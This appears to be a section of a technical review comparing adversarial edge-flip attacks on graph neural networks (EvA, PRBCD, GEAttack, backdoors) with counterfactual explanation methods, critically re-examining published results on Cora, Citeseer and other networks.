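Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, compared these attacks under the same conditions. They used 50 targets per run, including the nodes with the most and the fewest edges, and ran the test three times on each of five data splits. The attackers didn't know the model's weights and had to train a stand-in model. The table gives the percentage of a GCN's predictions that each evasion attack changed with a single flip. PRBCD is a later version of PGD that works on a random block of node pairs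 at a time. The simple baseline picks edges using node degrees and features, without gradients or a stand-in model.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 13.2 | 15.2 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 25.5 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 25.5 |
| PRBCD | 32.1 | 34.5 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 28.1 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 25.6 |

A single flip has no other flips to interact with, so this is the easiest case for gradients. The gradient attacks did about as well as the two that test whole flips, and PRBCD did best. But attacks with similar success rates could still have chosen different edges, or even succeeded on different targets.

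The rankings in such comparisons also depend on the set-up. In Alom and colleagues' own poisoning tests on Cora, GOttack changed 41.5% of a GCN's predictions with one flip and Nettack changed 34.1%. In the poisoning part of the later benchmark, which several of the same researchers ran, GOttack changed 33.3% and Nettack 33.5%.

### Searching for whole sets

Choosing one edge at a time can fail even if the attacker measures every flip exactly. Suppose an attacker can add two of four edges, numbered 4 to 7, and the margin is

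m = 0.7 − 0.3A₄ − 0.3A₅ − ReLU(0.8A₆ + 0.8A₇ − 0.7)

Edges 4 and 5 each lower the margin by 0.3. Edges 6 and 7 each lower it by only 0.1 alone, because one edge barely switches on the hidden unit, but together they lower it by 0.9. An attacker who tests single flips adds edge 4 and then edge 5, which leaves a margin of 0.1. Adding edges 6 and 7 instead would have left a margin of −0.2 and changed the prediction, but the attacker has to test those two edges together to find the pair.

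EvA, an attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm to search over whole sets of edge flips. It starts with a population of random sets, usually 1,024, and scores each one by running the model with all its flips in place, so the score includes any interactions between them. It then keeps the best sets, combines parts of them into new ones, changes some flips at random, and repeats the process for 500 rounds. The search needs no gradients, but it runs the model many times.

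Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared EvA with PRBCD on single targets, with budgets from one to ten flips. PRBCD did better with one flip, and EvA did better with two or more. On Cora-ML, PRBCD failed to change the predictions for 16 nodes with ten flips, while EvA failed on two. Both attacks used the tanh-margin loss, which for a single target ranks flips in the same order as the margin, so the difference comes from how the attacks searched.

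EvA's poorer result with one flip shows that it does not search exhaustively. Only 2,809 possible edges touch a target node in Cora-ML, so an attacker could test each of them and be certain of finding the best one.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute the pattern to interactions between edges. The greedy attacker in the four-edge example fails with a budget of two, so their claim that a greedy approach can find the best solution for budgets of up to two isn't true in general. In their results, EvA was already ahead of PRBCD at that budget.

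EvA's advantage was also large when it attacked many nodes at once. A GCN on Cora-ML classified 81% of the nodes correctly before the attack. With a budget of 5% of the edges attached to the attacked nodes, PRBCD reduced this to 66% and EvA to 53%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack.

Much of EvA's strength in these larger attacks comes from its objective. When the same search maximised cross-entropy instead of the number of errors, accuracy fell only to 73%. Cross-entropy keeps rising as wrong predictions get worse, so the attack wastes flips on nodes that the model already misclassifies. PRBCD's tanh-margin loss reduces this problem, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues suspect that PRBCD also gets stuck at solutions that no small change improves. An attack on a single target can't waste flips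 on other nodes, so the single-target result is better evidence about the choice of edges.

The two attacks also distributed their flips differently. Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared the attacks' choices over ten runs with a budget of 10%. Both attacks mostly connected to nodes with few edges, but EvA more often chose nodes with many edges and nodes with large margins. It also spread its changes more evenly across the classes. These results describe the kinds of nodes the attacks chose, and don't show how many of the same edges they flipped.

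### When agreement comes from a shared error

In the four-edge example, edges 6 and 7 have zero gradient on the original graph because the hidden unit is off. An explainer that ranks edges by gradient picks edges 4 and 5, as do FGA and PGD when they start from the original graph. Although the explanation and the attacks agree, the attacks fail and the explanation isn't a valid counterfactual. A search over pairs of edges finds edges 6 and 7, which neither the explainer nor the attacks chose.

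Explanations and attacks can agree beyond the first gradient. Like PGD, CF-GNNExplainer uses gradient descent on continuous variables before converting them to discrete edge changes. If both methods start from the same graph and use similar losses, they may get stuck in the same local optimum. A high overlap between the edges they choose would then partly reflect how similar the two procedures are.

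Comparing an explanation with EvA's choices would be a better test, because EvA doesn't use gradients. Still, a low overlap wouldn't prove the explanation wrong, because different sets of flips may change the same prediction. The most informative targets are nodes whose predictions a search can change but a gradient attack can't. Cora-ML had at least 14 such nodes, since PRBCD failed on 16 and EvA on only two. For those nodes, an explainer that reproduced PRBCD's choices would list edge flips that leave the prediction unchanged.

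## Do explainers find the edges an attack has added?

Two studies, by Zhang and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, have measured how much an attack's edges overlap with an explanation. Both attacked a GCN mainly by adding edges, then ran an explainer on the changed graph. Their results are therefore about explanations of the changed graph, whereas Hypothesis 1 is about explanations of the original.

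### Similarity scores on Cora

Zhang and colleagues chose 280 Cora papers that a two-layer GCN classified correctly and used GOttack to attack each one with five edge flips, nearly all additions. The attack changed the prediction for 225 papers and failed for 55. They then ran GNNExplainer on each changed graph and compared the explanation with the attack's edges, using the three similarity measures in Hypothesis 1. More similar graphs have a lower edit distance, a larger common subgraph and a higher embedding similarity.

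| Measure | All 280 | Successful attacks (225) | Failed attacks (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Common subgraph | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

The score of 0.33 doesn't necessarily mean that a third of the edges match, because the scores can't all be simple counts of shared edges. Suppose an attack and an explanation have five edges each and share two. The shared fraction is 2/5, or 0.4. Turning one set into the other takes six edits (three removals and three additions) out of a possible ten, which gives a distance of 0.6. These two scores always add up to 1 when the sets are the same size. The sum can be lower when the sizes differ, but no combination of sizes gives a distance of 0.37 together with a shared fraction of 0.33.

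The scores may partly measure shape or shared nodes rather than shared edges. Five edges added to a target form a star with the target at its centre, and so do five of the target's original edges. A measure that ignores which nodes the edges lead to would rate the two stars as identical, although they have no edge in common. Zhang and colleagues describe structural similarity as overlap in "nodes or edges", and the target node will usually be in both graphs, so they could overlap without sharing an edge.

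All three scores are better for successful attacks than for failed ones. This difference would appear whatever a pre-attack explanation contained, because GNNExplainer looks for edges that support the class predicted after the attack. If the attack succeeded, that is the new, wrong class, and the attacker chose the added edges because they move the prediction away from the correct one. If the attack failed, it is the original class, and most of the added edges make that class less likely. This is a simpler explanation than that of Zhang and colleagues, who take the difference as evidence that effective attacks "resemble the explanatory structures that counterfactual methods would identify".

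The failed attacks also serve as a rough baseline. GNNExplainer wouldn't be expected to favor the added edges in those cases, yet the common subgraph score is still 0.24, almost three-quarters of the score for successful attacks. The comparison is imperfect because attacks probably fail more often on papers with many citations. Five added edges are a smaller share of the edges around such a paper, so any explanation would contain fewer of them by chance.

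The accompanying text also gives an embedding similarity of 0.88 for papers the model misclassified. If the model was already wrong about them before the attack, the similarity could be high without the attack changing the prediction, as long as the added edges supported the class the model predicted.

Besides its use of post-attack explanations, the experiment has other gaps as a test of Hypothesis 1. The proof assumes a PGD attack and a ranking by gradient size, but the experiment uses GOttack and GNNExplainer. He, Mishne and colleagues showed in a simplified setting that GNNExplainer's weights depend mainly on the gradient's sign. The experiment also lacks a baseline of random edges to show how much similarity to expect by chance.

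Zhang and colleagues used a post-attack explanation because most counterfactual explainers can't add edges. But elsewhere in the paper they ran two that can, C2Explainer and INDUCE, on Cora. C2Explainer changed 61% of predictions with an average of 0.58 added edges, and INDUCE changed 17% with an average of 1.50. They could have compared these pre-attack explanations directly with the attack, at least for the Cora papers whose predictions the explainers changed. Their own explainer, ATEX-CF, would be a poor choice for this test because it takes its candidate edges from GOttack.

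### Added edges in a list of fifteen

Fan and colleagues tested whether an inspector could find tampering among the edges that GNNExplainer ranks highest, and they did include a random baseline. Their study appeared in 2021 and was formally published in 2023.

The researchers attacked a two-layer GCN on Citeseer, Cora and ACM. The ACM network links papers by the same author. Each test used 40 target nodes: the 10 with the highest scores, the 10 with the lowest, and 20 chosen at random. The attacker could only add edges between the target and other nodes, and could add at most as many as the target originally had. Most of the attacks were meant to make the GCN predict a particular wrong class. GNNExplainer then ranked the edges of the changed graph, and the researchers looked for the added edges among its top 15.

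They report recall and normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Recall is the share of added edges that appear in the list, and NDCG also depends on their positions. An added edge in position r earns 1/log₂(r + 1) points, so first place earns 1 and fourth place earns 0.43. NDCG divides the total by the highest total possible.

Suppose the attacker added two edges. If they rank first and fourth, the total is 1.43 out of a possible 1.63, and NDCG is 88%. If they rank seventh and ninth, NDCG is 39%, so a score of about 40% can come from added edges in the middle of the list. Fan and colleagues found an NDCG of about 40% for targets with few edges in a preliminary test with Nettack, but concluded from it that added edges were likely to rank near the top.

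The table gives their main results in percent. The random attack links the target to random nodes of the desired wrong class. FGA chooses edges by gradient, and targeted FGA does the same to move the target into a particular wrong class. IG-Attack, from *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019), chooses edges by integrated gradients because ordinary gradients can be inaccurate about the effect of adding or removing a whole edge.

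| Attack | Citeseer NDCG | Citeseer recall | Cora NDCG | Cora recall | ACM NDCG | ACM recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.2 | 63.8 | 34.2 | 55.4 | 36.7 | 34.1 |
| Nettack | 38.5 | 66.5 | 36.5 | 63.8 | 46.9 | 43.7 |
| IG-Attack | 40.3 | 65.7 | 38.1 | 67.7 | 41.2 | 44.5 |
| FGA | 47.2 | 74.6 | 43.2 | 72.7 | 38.6 | 38.2 |
| Targeted FGA | 46.6 | 74.6 | 43.4 | 72.8 | 38.2 | 38.3 |

On Citeseer, GNNExplainer listed 75% of the edges that targeted FGA added, but it also listed 64% of the random ones. Measured by NDCG, Nettack's edges were slightly harder to detect than random edges on Citeseer and slightly easier on Cora. Targeted FGA's edges were easier to detect than random edges on both networks, by 7 points on Citeseer and 9 on Cora. The printed standard deviations appear to be fractions. If so, the differences for targeted FGA are roughly three times their standard errors,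 while those for Nettack are well within the noise.

Targeted FGA and Nettack both succeeded on at least 99% of targets on the two citation networks, so their success rates don't explain the difference in how visible their edges are. The difference may arise because targeted FGA and GNNExplainer use similar gradients. Targeted FGA picks the edges with the largest gradients of a cross-entropy loss for the wrong class, and once the attack has succeeded, GNNExplainer trains its weights on a similar loss for the same class. Nettack instead tests the effect of adding or removing a whole edge.

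But the order was reversed on ACM, where Nettack's edges were the most visible, at 10 points above random, and targeted FGA's were only 1.5 points above. The ACM scores varied by about 9 to 14 points between runs, so neither difference is reliable. Still, these results don't support a general rule that gradient attacks leave the most visible edges.

The random baseline may also make the other attacks look more visible than they are. Random edges produced the desired class for only 54% of Citeseer targets and 63% of Cora targets. For most of the rest, GNNExplainer was presumably explaining the original class, which the added edges don't support. If the averages include these failures, leaving them out would probably raise the baseline and narrow the gap to targeted FGA.

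### A rule that ignores the model

Even the random attack has a recall of 55% to 64% on the citation networks, and much of that probably comes from the size of the budget. If an attacker adds as many edges as the target already had, half of the target's edges are now ones the attacker added.

An inspector could ignore the model and list the target's own edges first, in random order. If the target started with seven edges or fewer, it has at most 14 after the attack, so they all fit in a list of 15 and recall is 100%. Papers average about 3.5 edges in this version of Citeseer and 4.1 in this version of Cora, so this would cover most of them.

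The rule also gives a high NDCG, with an expected value of 77% for a target that started with four edges. The expected value is lower for targets with more edges, but never below 50%, because on average the attacker added half of the listed edges. GNNExplainer's best score in the table is 47%.

The rule depends on knowing that the attacker changes only the target's own edges. Every attack in the study did this, and someone inspecting a suspicious prediction would have good reason to start with those edges anyway. GNNExplainer evidently ranked many edges elsewhere in the neighbourhood above the added ones.

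One likely reason is that GNNExplainer relies on the gradient's sign. After an attack, it tends to give a high weight to every edge that supports the wrong class, whether or not the attacker added it. An added edge could have the largest gradient and still rank below several genuine edges with small gradients of the same sign. These tests therefore can't show how well a ranking by gradient size would have done.

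### A second explainer

Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison with PGExplainer, which scores edges with a trained neural network, and reported the results for Citeseer.

| Attack | NDCG | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.9 | 27.4 |
| Targeted FGA | 22.9 | 39.7 |
| Nettack | 23.1 | 40.5 |
| IG-Attack | 26.8 | 43.7 |

PGExplainer found fewer added edges than GNNExplainer for every attack, but it separated the attacks from the random baseline more clearly. On Citeseer, GNNExplainer detected Nettack's edges about as well as random ones, while PGExplainer's NDCG was more than 50% higher for Nettack's edges than for random ones. Whether an attack overlaps with the explanation more than chance would predict therefore depends on the explainer. PGExplainer's scores also varied by 6 to 11 points between runs, so the order of the three attacks is uncertain.

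### An attack that hides its edges

The main purpose of the study was to build an attack that avoids this kind of inspection. Where the attacks by Li and colleagues change an explanation and leave the prediction alone, GEAttack changes the prediction while trying to keep its own edges out of the explanation. It repeats three steps for each edge it adds:

1. It imitates a few steps of GNNExplainer's training on the current graph. This gives a mask value M_e for each pair of nodes, and a higher value means a more visible edge.
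2. It adds up the mask values for the edges it could still add to the target, and includes the total in its loss as a penalty:

   loss = −log p(desired wrong class) + λ · Σ M_e

3. It differentiates this loss through the imitated training and adds the edge that promises the largest reduction.

The number λ sets how much the attack values hiding. At λ = 0, GEAttack is an ordinary gradient attack.

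The two parts of the loss conflict. An edge that supports the wrong class helps the attack, but GNNExplainer raises the edge's weight for the same reason. With a single imitated training step, differentiating the loss gives each absent edge the score

score(e) = g_full − c · g_masked

Here g_full is the gradient of −log p for the wrong class on the current graph, and g_masked is the gradient of the same quantity on the graph GNNExplainer starts from, where every edge has a reduced weight. The constant c combines λ with the explainer's step size and the slope of the function that turns mask values into weights. The attack adds the edge with the most negative score.

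| Edge | g_full | g_masked | Score with c = 0 | Score with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

The penalty makes the attack add edge 2 instead of edge 1. Edge 2 does almost as much damage but has little effect on the graph that the explainer starts from. If the two gradients were the same for every edge, a penalty with c below 1 would shrink all the scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. GEAttack can hide edges systematically only because an edge's gradient in a GCN depends on the weights of the edges around it.

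The table compares GEAttack with the random attack, targeted FGA and a simpler way of hiding edges. Success is the percentage of targets that ended up in the wrong class the attacker wanted.

| Attack | Citeseer success | Cora success | ACM success | Citeseer NDCG | Cora NDCG | ACM NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.3 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 39.2 | 34.2 | 36.7 |
| Targeted FGA | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 46.6 | 43.4 | 38.2 |
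| Targeted FGA, avoiding explained nodes | 98.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 47.0 | 43.5 | 38.1 |
| GEAttack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 36.1 | 35.6 | 24.4 |

GEAttack succeeded on every target, even though its edges ranked about as low as random ones on the citation networks and much lower on ACM. This is evidence that a successful attack doesn't have to add edges that stand out in a post-attack explanation, at least when the explainer is GNNExplainer.

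GEAttack lowers the rank of its added edges in the explainer's list more than it removes them from the list. GNNExplainer's top 15 edges still contained 64% of them on Citeseer, 65% on Cora and 38% on ACM, at least as high a share as for random edges on each network. Someone who checked all 15 would find most of the added edges on Citeseer and Cora, but would often miss them by checking only the first few. On Citeseer, a version of the attack against PGExplainer succeeded on 99% of targets. PGExplainer detected the added edges with an NDCG of 16.5 and a recall of 29%, both slightly above the random baseline.

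Putting more weight on hiding the edges (a larger λ) eventually makes the attack less successful. On Cora, GEAttack still reached the desired class for every target at λ = 20, but for only 95% at λ = 50. Beyond that point, the added edges became no harder to detect. GEAttack needed only a rough imitation of GNNExplainer, since fewer than three training steps were enough.

The simpler method in the table runs GNNExplainer first and then prevents the attacker from connecting the target to any node in the explanation. It made no difference on any of the three networks. An explanation of about 20 edges rules out at most a few dozen of Cora's 2,485 papers. Those papers are already near the target, whereas an attacker can connect the target to papers anywhere in the network. So the edges GNNExplainer picks before an attack are a poor guide to which new edges it will pick afterwards.

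### Integrated gradients and backdoors

Neither study tested a gradient explainer on the attacked graph. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024) did so for backdoor attacks in *E-SAGE*. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model later predicts a class of the attacker's choice when a small subgraph, the trigger, is inserted. The researchers scored edges with integrated gradients. When they attached a trigger to a node, the highest edge score rose sharply, and the highest-scoring edge tended to be near the end of the edge list, where they had put the trigger.

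They turned this into a defence that deletes the top-scoring edge if its score is above a threshold, recomputes the scores, and repeats. Against a backdoor attack called UGBA, the defence cut the attacker's success rate from 80% to 6% on Cora and from 93% to 6% on Pubmed. It also deleted useful edges. On a Cora model that had not been attacked, accuracy fell from 83% to 78%, although it did not fall on the two larger networks.

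This is the best evidence that a gradient explainer can find added edges, but a backdoor is an easy case. The attacker has trained the model to respond to the trigger, so the trigger's edge is influential by design. An evasion attacker can only exploit what the model has already learned. Yuan and colleagues also don't report what share of the inserted edges the explainer ranked first, or how random edges would have scored.

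Explainers don't always find the trigger, even when the attack is a backdoor. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) gives two examples from whole-graph classification. GNNExplainer's explanation contained all six trigger edges in one and left out most of them in the other. PGExplainer was similarly inconsistent.

Added edges can also hide one another. Yuan and colleagues found that deleting edges in a single round failed against TDGIA, an attack that attaches several new nodes to a target, because the strongest added edges made the others look unimportant. Similarly, in the earlier example of two neighbours that supply the same evidence, deleting one edge doubles the other's integrated gradients score.

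On Cora, GOttack made five flips per target, while ATEX-CF needed fewer than two on average to change a prediction. Several of GOttack's flips were therefore probably redundant, and an accurate explainer might give those edges low scores, which would lower the measured overlap. A study could first discard any flip that the attack doesn't need, then compare the rest with the explanation.

Xian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GISExplainer*, used accuracy as an indirect measure of whether explanations contain the added edges. They attacked ten targets with Nettack and a reinforcement learning attack, explained the resulting predictions, and repaired the graph by treating the edges in each explanation as suspect. Accuracy improved, but they chose what to remove with a rule based on how similar neighbouring nodes are, which could catch added edges by itself. They don't report how many of the attacker's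 edges were in the explanations.

### The missing comparison

Testing Hypothesis 1 requires comparing a gradient ranking of the original graph with the edges that a PGD attack then flips. No published study appears to have done this, so the claim in Zhang and colleagues' proof remains untested as stated.

The closest work is *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (Sun, Valente and colleagues, 2021), which uses one optimisation method, with flip variables like those in PGD, both to explain predictions and to attack them. It also links explanation and attack through the gradient's sign. Edges with positive gradients support the prediction and belong in a factual explanation, while strengthening edges with negative gradients attacks the prediction. The paper measures how well each use works, but not whether both select the same edges.

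In one of their examples, the explanation and the attack picked different edges. The model labels objects in a photograph using a graph of which objects tend to appear together. For a picture of a person on a motorcycle, the most important edge in the explanation ran from "person" to "motorcycle". The attack left that edge unchanged but deleted one from "handbag" to "person" and added one from "wine glass" to "motorcycle", after which the model's top label was "wine glass". A single example is little evidence of how much the two usually overlap, and an explanation made of existing edges couldn't have included the added one.

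A proper test on Cora would take the absent edges whose addition is predicted to lower the margin, rank them by the size of the predicted drop, and count how many of the top five a five-flip PGD attack adds. It would do the same for existing edges and deletions. For additions, a fair baseline would be edges to five random papers from the class the attack targets. These would share only about 0.06 edges with the attack on average, because a class has almost 400 papers, so an average overlap of one edge would be far above chance. If PGD starts from the unchanged graph and uses the margin as its loss, it already computes the necessary gradients in its first step, and a researcher would only have to save them.

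## Using explanations to attack and attacks to explain

Several teams have used explanations to attack or attacks to explain. Their experiments test whether explanations and attacks find edges with similar effects, which is weaker evidence than showing that they find the same edges. If several different sets of edges can change a prediction, an attack based on the explanation could succeed, and an explanation based on the attack could be correct, even if the original explanation and attack shared no edges.

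### Attacks guided by an explainer

Chanda, Gheshlaghi and Yahya Soltani (2023), in *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation*, used explainers to decide where in a graph to make changes. Their attack works as follows:

1. It runs an explainer on every node and keeps the k highest-ranked edges from each explanation.
2. It pools these edges and marks every node that touches one of them as important.
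3. It deletes random edges between important nodes of the same class, and adds random edges between important nodes of different classes.

The attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible across 1,000 test nodes, and needs full access to the trained model to run the explainer. The table gives the percentage of test nodes that a two-layer GCN misclassified. k was 2 for GNNExplainer and 1,000 for PGExplainer.

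| Explainer | Changes to the graph | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 18.8 | 28.3 |
| GNNExplainer | mostly additions | 35.5 | 51.7 |
| GNNExplainer | mostly deletions | 30.4 | 39.6 |
| PGExplainer | mostly additions | 27.1 | 38.8 |
| PGExplainer | mostly deletions | 26.4 | 36.5 |

To test whether the explainer helped, Chanda and colleagues also made random changes across all the nodes in Cora. They varied the ratio of additions to deletions from one to seven. At every ratio, the GCN made more errors when the changes were among the nodes that GNNExplainer had marked.

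This shows that an explainer can help an attacker choose nodes, but not that it finds the edges an attacker should flip. None of the explanations contained the added edges, and the deleted edges didn't have to be in any explanation either. The explainer may also have been unnecessary. A node with many neighbours has more chances to appear in some explanation, and a misleading edge attached to it can affect more predictions. An attacker who chose well-connected nodes without using an explainer might have done as well, but the study didn't test this.

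PGExplainer's results may be weaker because its explanations are so large. A thousand edges is more than most Cora papers have within two steps, so the pooled list probably marked nearly every node as important. Chanda and colleagues instead suggest that PGExplainer is better suited to explaining graphs the model hasn't seen in training.

They conclude that adding edges between classes does more damage than deleting edges within a class, and the journal version, Chanda, Gheshlaghi and Yahyasoltani (2025), repeats this. The attacks that mostly added edges caused more errors, although they changed the total number of edges by less than 5% and the others changed it by well over 5%. But these percentages measure net change, so additions and deletions offset each other. An attacker who adds 300 edges and deletes 100 makes 400 changes but raises the total by only 200. The attacks that mostly added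 edges could therefore have been larger than they appear.

In *Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks for Network Intrusion Detection*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025) used attacks to grade explainers of models that detect intruders in a graph of computer network traffic. Explainers pick out different parts of the graph, and there is no automatic way to tell which is right. The researchers therefore rated an explainer as more accurate if attacks guided by its explanations did more damage. They compared five explainers on two public datasets of real traffic, and integrated gradients came out best.

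This grading method assumes that accurate explanations help attackers, so its results can't be evidence that they do. The results do suggest that gradient scores are useful for choosing what to attack. They also show how much an explainer's rating depends on the test, because in the GXAttack experiments integrated gradients was worse at finding planted patterns than a random choice of edges.

Defences are another possible link between the two fields. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark by Lukyanov and others in which most defences against attacks also improved explanations, though the effect varied with the type of GNN. A model that reacts less to small changes may be both harder to attack and easier to explain, even if attacks and explanations involve different edges.

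### Attacks as explanations

In *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence*, Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack can serve as an explainer. They used BA-Shapes, a synthetic network of 700 nodes in which small house-shaped patterns are attached to a random network. The model predicts whether a node is in a house and, if so, where in the house. To make the comparison fair, the researchers restricted Nettack to deleting edges within three steps of the target.

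Mohammadi and colleagues measured necessity, the share of predictions that change when the edges in the explanation are removed. CF-GNNExplainer scored 0.61 with an average of 2.4 deletions. CF², which looks for edges that are both necessary and sufficient for a prediction, scored 0.73 with 5.7 deletions. A version of CF² that aimed only to change the prediction scored 0.72 with 7.8 deletions. When Nettack could make only a few deletions, it changed more predictions than either explainer. They plot this result but don't give figures for Nettack.

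One likely reason is that Nettack tests the effect of flipping an entire edge, while CF-GNNExplainer follows the gradients of a continuous mask. The comparison may also depend on the model. When Mohammadi and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier CF² results, CF²'s necessity score ranged from 0.58 to 0.90, depending on the classifier and data preparation.

This experiment could have tested overlap directly, because Nettack and both explainers chose from existing edges around the same targets. The researchers report how often each method changed the prediction, but not how many of the same edges the methods deleted.

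An attack is less useful as an explanation when it has to make every edge change its budget allows. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on BA-Shapes, Nettack always made five edge flips (additions or deletions) and changed 64% of predictions. CF-GNNExplainer changed the same share by deleting an average of only 1.3 edges.

ATEX-CF uses an attack, GOttack, only to suggest edges to add. The candidate changes are these additions and the deletion of any edge near the target. ATEX-CF gives each candidate a value between −1 and 1, then adds the edge if the value is above 0.5, deletes it if the value is below −0.5, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If more edges qualify than the budget allows, the method keeps the ones with the largest values.

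The method improves these numbers by gradient descent. Rounding them to whole flips would normally block the gradient, so ATEX-CF runs the GNN on the rounded graph but updates the numbers as if it hadn't rounded them, a technique called a straight-through estimator. The loss rewards a changed prediction and penalises both the number of flips and unnatural changes to the graph, such as a large relative change in a node's degree. Adding an edge to a node with three neighbours counts as 1/4 on the degree measure, compared with 1/41 for a node with 40 neighbours.

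To find out how much the attack contributes, Zhang and colleagues replaced GOttack's suggestions with Nettack's or with random edges. In another test, they ruled out additions by giving each one a weight of six when the budget was five. The table shows the results for a GCN on Cora.

| Source of possible additions | Predictions changed (%) | Average additions | Average deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
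| GOttack | 69 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Nettack | 67 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random edges | 46 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| None | 43 | 0 | 1.59 |

Allowing random additions raised the success rate by only 3 points over deletions alone, while GOttack's suggestions raised it by 26. This is good evidence that attacks find edges that are useful for counterfactual explanations. It doesn't show that there is one special set of edges for both methods to find, because GOttack and Nettack choose edges differently and their suggestions were about equally useful.

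### Why additions can work when deletions fail

Zhang and colleagues explain the advantage of additions with two propositions about a simplified model. The model gives the target node v a score for its current class:

s_v = b + Σ w_u · r_u, summed over the neighbours u

Here b comes from the target's own features, r_u is the evidence for the class from neighbour u, and w_u is the non-negative weight on that evidence. The model predicts the class if the score is above zero. Every neighbour is assumed to belong to the same class as the target, so no r_u is negative.

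Under Proposition A.1, if b plus the smallest contribution from any neighbour is above zero, deleting edges does not change the prediction as long as at least one neighbour remains. Under Proposition A.2, if the score is m and each of several absent edges would lower it by at least δ, adding m/δ of them, rounded up, is enough to change the prediction.

For example, let b be −0.2 and let three neighbours contribute 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, for a score of 1.5. Deleting the two neighbours that contribute most leaves 0.1, so the prediction doesn't change. If each new edge lowers the score by 0.8, adding two brings it to −0.1 and changes the prediction. With a budget of two flips, an attacker or explainer must therefore add at least one edge to succeed. With a budget of three, deleting every neighbour would also work, because it leaves −0.2.

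The result depends heavily on the assumption that all neighbours share the target's class. Suppose the target also has a neighbour from another class that contributes −0.4, so the score is 1.1. Deleting the two most helpful neighbours now lowers the score to −0.3, so two deletions are enough. On Cora, 81% of edges join papers on the same topic. If edges were independent, a paper with four neighbours would share its topic with all of them only about 43% of the time.

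Leaving out degree weights matters less here than it did for ranking edges, because averaging instead of summing would change the score's size but not its sign. A two-layer GCN differs from the model in a more important way, since deleting an edge between a neighbour and some other paper can change what that neighbour contributes.

Proposition A.2 also assumes that enough harmful edges exist. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset may contain no node that would change the target's label if connected to it. In addition, each new edge must lower the score by δ, however many edges the attacker has already added. If each added edge has a smaller effect than the one before, as the proof of Hypothesis 1 assumes, δ has to be the drop from the last edge.

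As evidence for the propositions, Zhang and colleagues ran CF-GNNExplainer on 280 correctly classified Cora papers and found counterfactual explanations for 54 (19%). GOttack, which mostly adds edges, had changed the classification of 225 of the 280. CF-GNNExplainer found explanations for a larger share of the misclassified papers, 76 of 220 (35%). This fits the propositions, since a misclassified paper is more likely to have neighbours from several classes.

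But a failed search doesn't prove that no set of deletions would work. In the main comparison on Cora, CF-GNNExplainer changed 49% of predictions. That is higher than its success rates of 19% and 35% on correctly classified and misclassified papers, so the tests must have differed in more than their mix of papers, perhaps in the trained model or the explainer's settings. For many papers, an exhaustive search would show whether any set of deletions works, since a paper with four neighbours has only 15 possible sets among its own edges.

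The propositions also suggest that additions should help most in networks where neighbours usually share a class. Zhang and colleagues' results for six networks don't follow that pattern. The six include Tree-Cycles, a synthetic network, and Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia articles.

| Network | Edges within a class (%) | Changed by CF-GNNExplainer (%) | Changed by ATEX-CF (%) | ATEX-CF additions | ATEX-CF deletions |
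|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 90 | 49 | 58 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Cora | 81 | 49 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| BA-Shapes | 80 | 64 | 83 | 1.21 | 0.03 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 66 | 45 | 90 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Loan-Decision | 47 | 45 | 68 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Chameleon | 24 | 39 | 84 | 1.16 | 0.48 |

ATEX-CF's lead over the deletion-only method was smallest on Tree-Cycles, where neighbours are most alike. It was 45 points on Chameleon, where most neighbours belong to different classes and the propositions don't apply. The two explainers differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of adding edges.

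A simpler explanation for much of the advantage may be that there are far more edges to add than to delete. A Cora paper with four neighbours can lose four edges of its own but could gain about 2,700. Even if the average addition does nothing, the best of 2,700 additions is likely to do more damage than the best of four deletions. This would also explain why random additions helped so little, while those suggested by an attack helped a lot.

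### Are they the same thing?

Attacks can clearly supply edges for explanations, but researchers disagree about whether a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example are the same thing. Wachter and others, who introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning in 2017, called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They said that, in practice, the two fields measure closeness to the original input differently and adversarial examples are often unrealistic inputs.

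Browne and Swift rejected both differences. They argued that a badly chosen measure of closeness may make an explanation less relevant, but it is still an explanation, and that adversarial inputs aren't necessarily unrealistic, since attackers can fool models in real settings. They judge an explanation by whether a person can understand the change. A higher salary means something to a loan applicant, but slightly different values for hundreds of pixels don't. By this standard, an edge flip found by an attack can be a good explanation, because "this paper cites that one" is easy to understand.

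Freiesleben answered with a thought experiment about a classifier that always gives the correct label. Its inputs still have counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for it to give a different label. For an image of a 3, the counterfactual might be a similar-looking 9. But the classifier has no adversarial examples, because nobody can fool it. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples therefore can't be the same kind of object. Freiesleben's definitions require adversarial examples, but not counterfactuals, to be misclassified.

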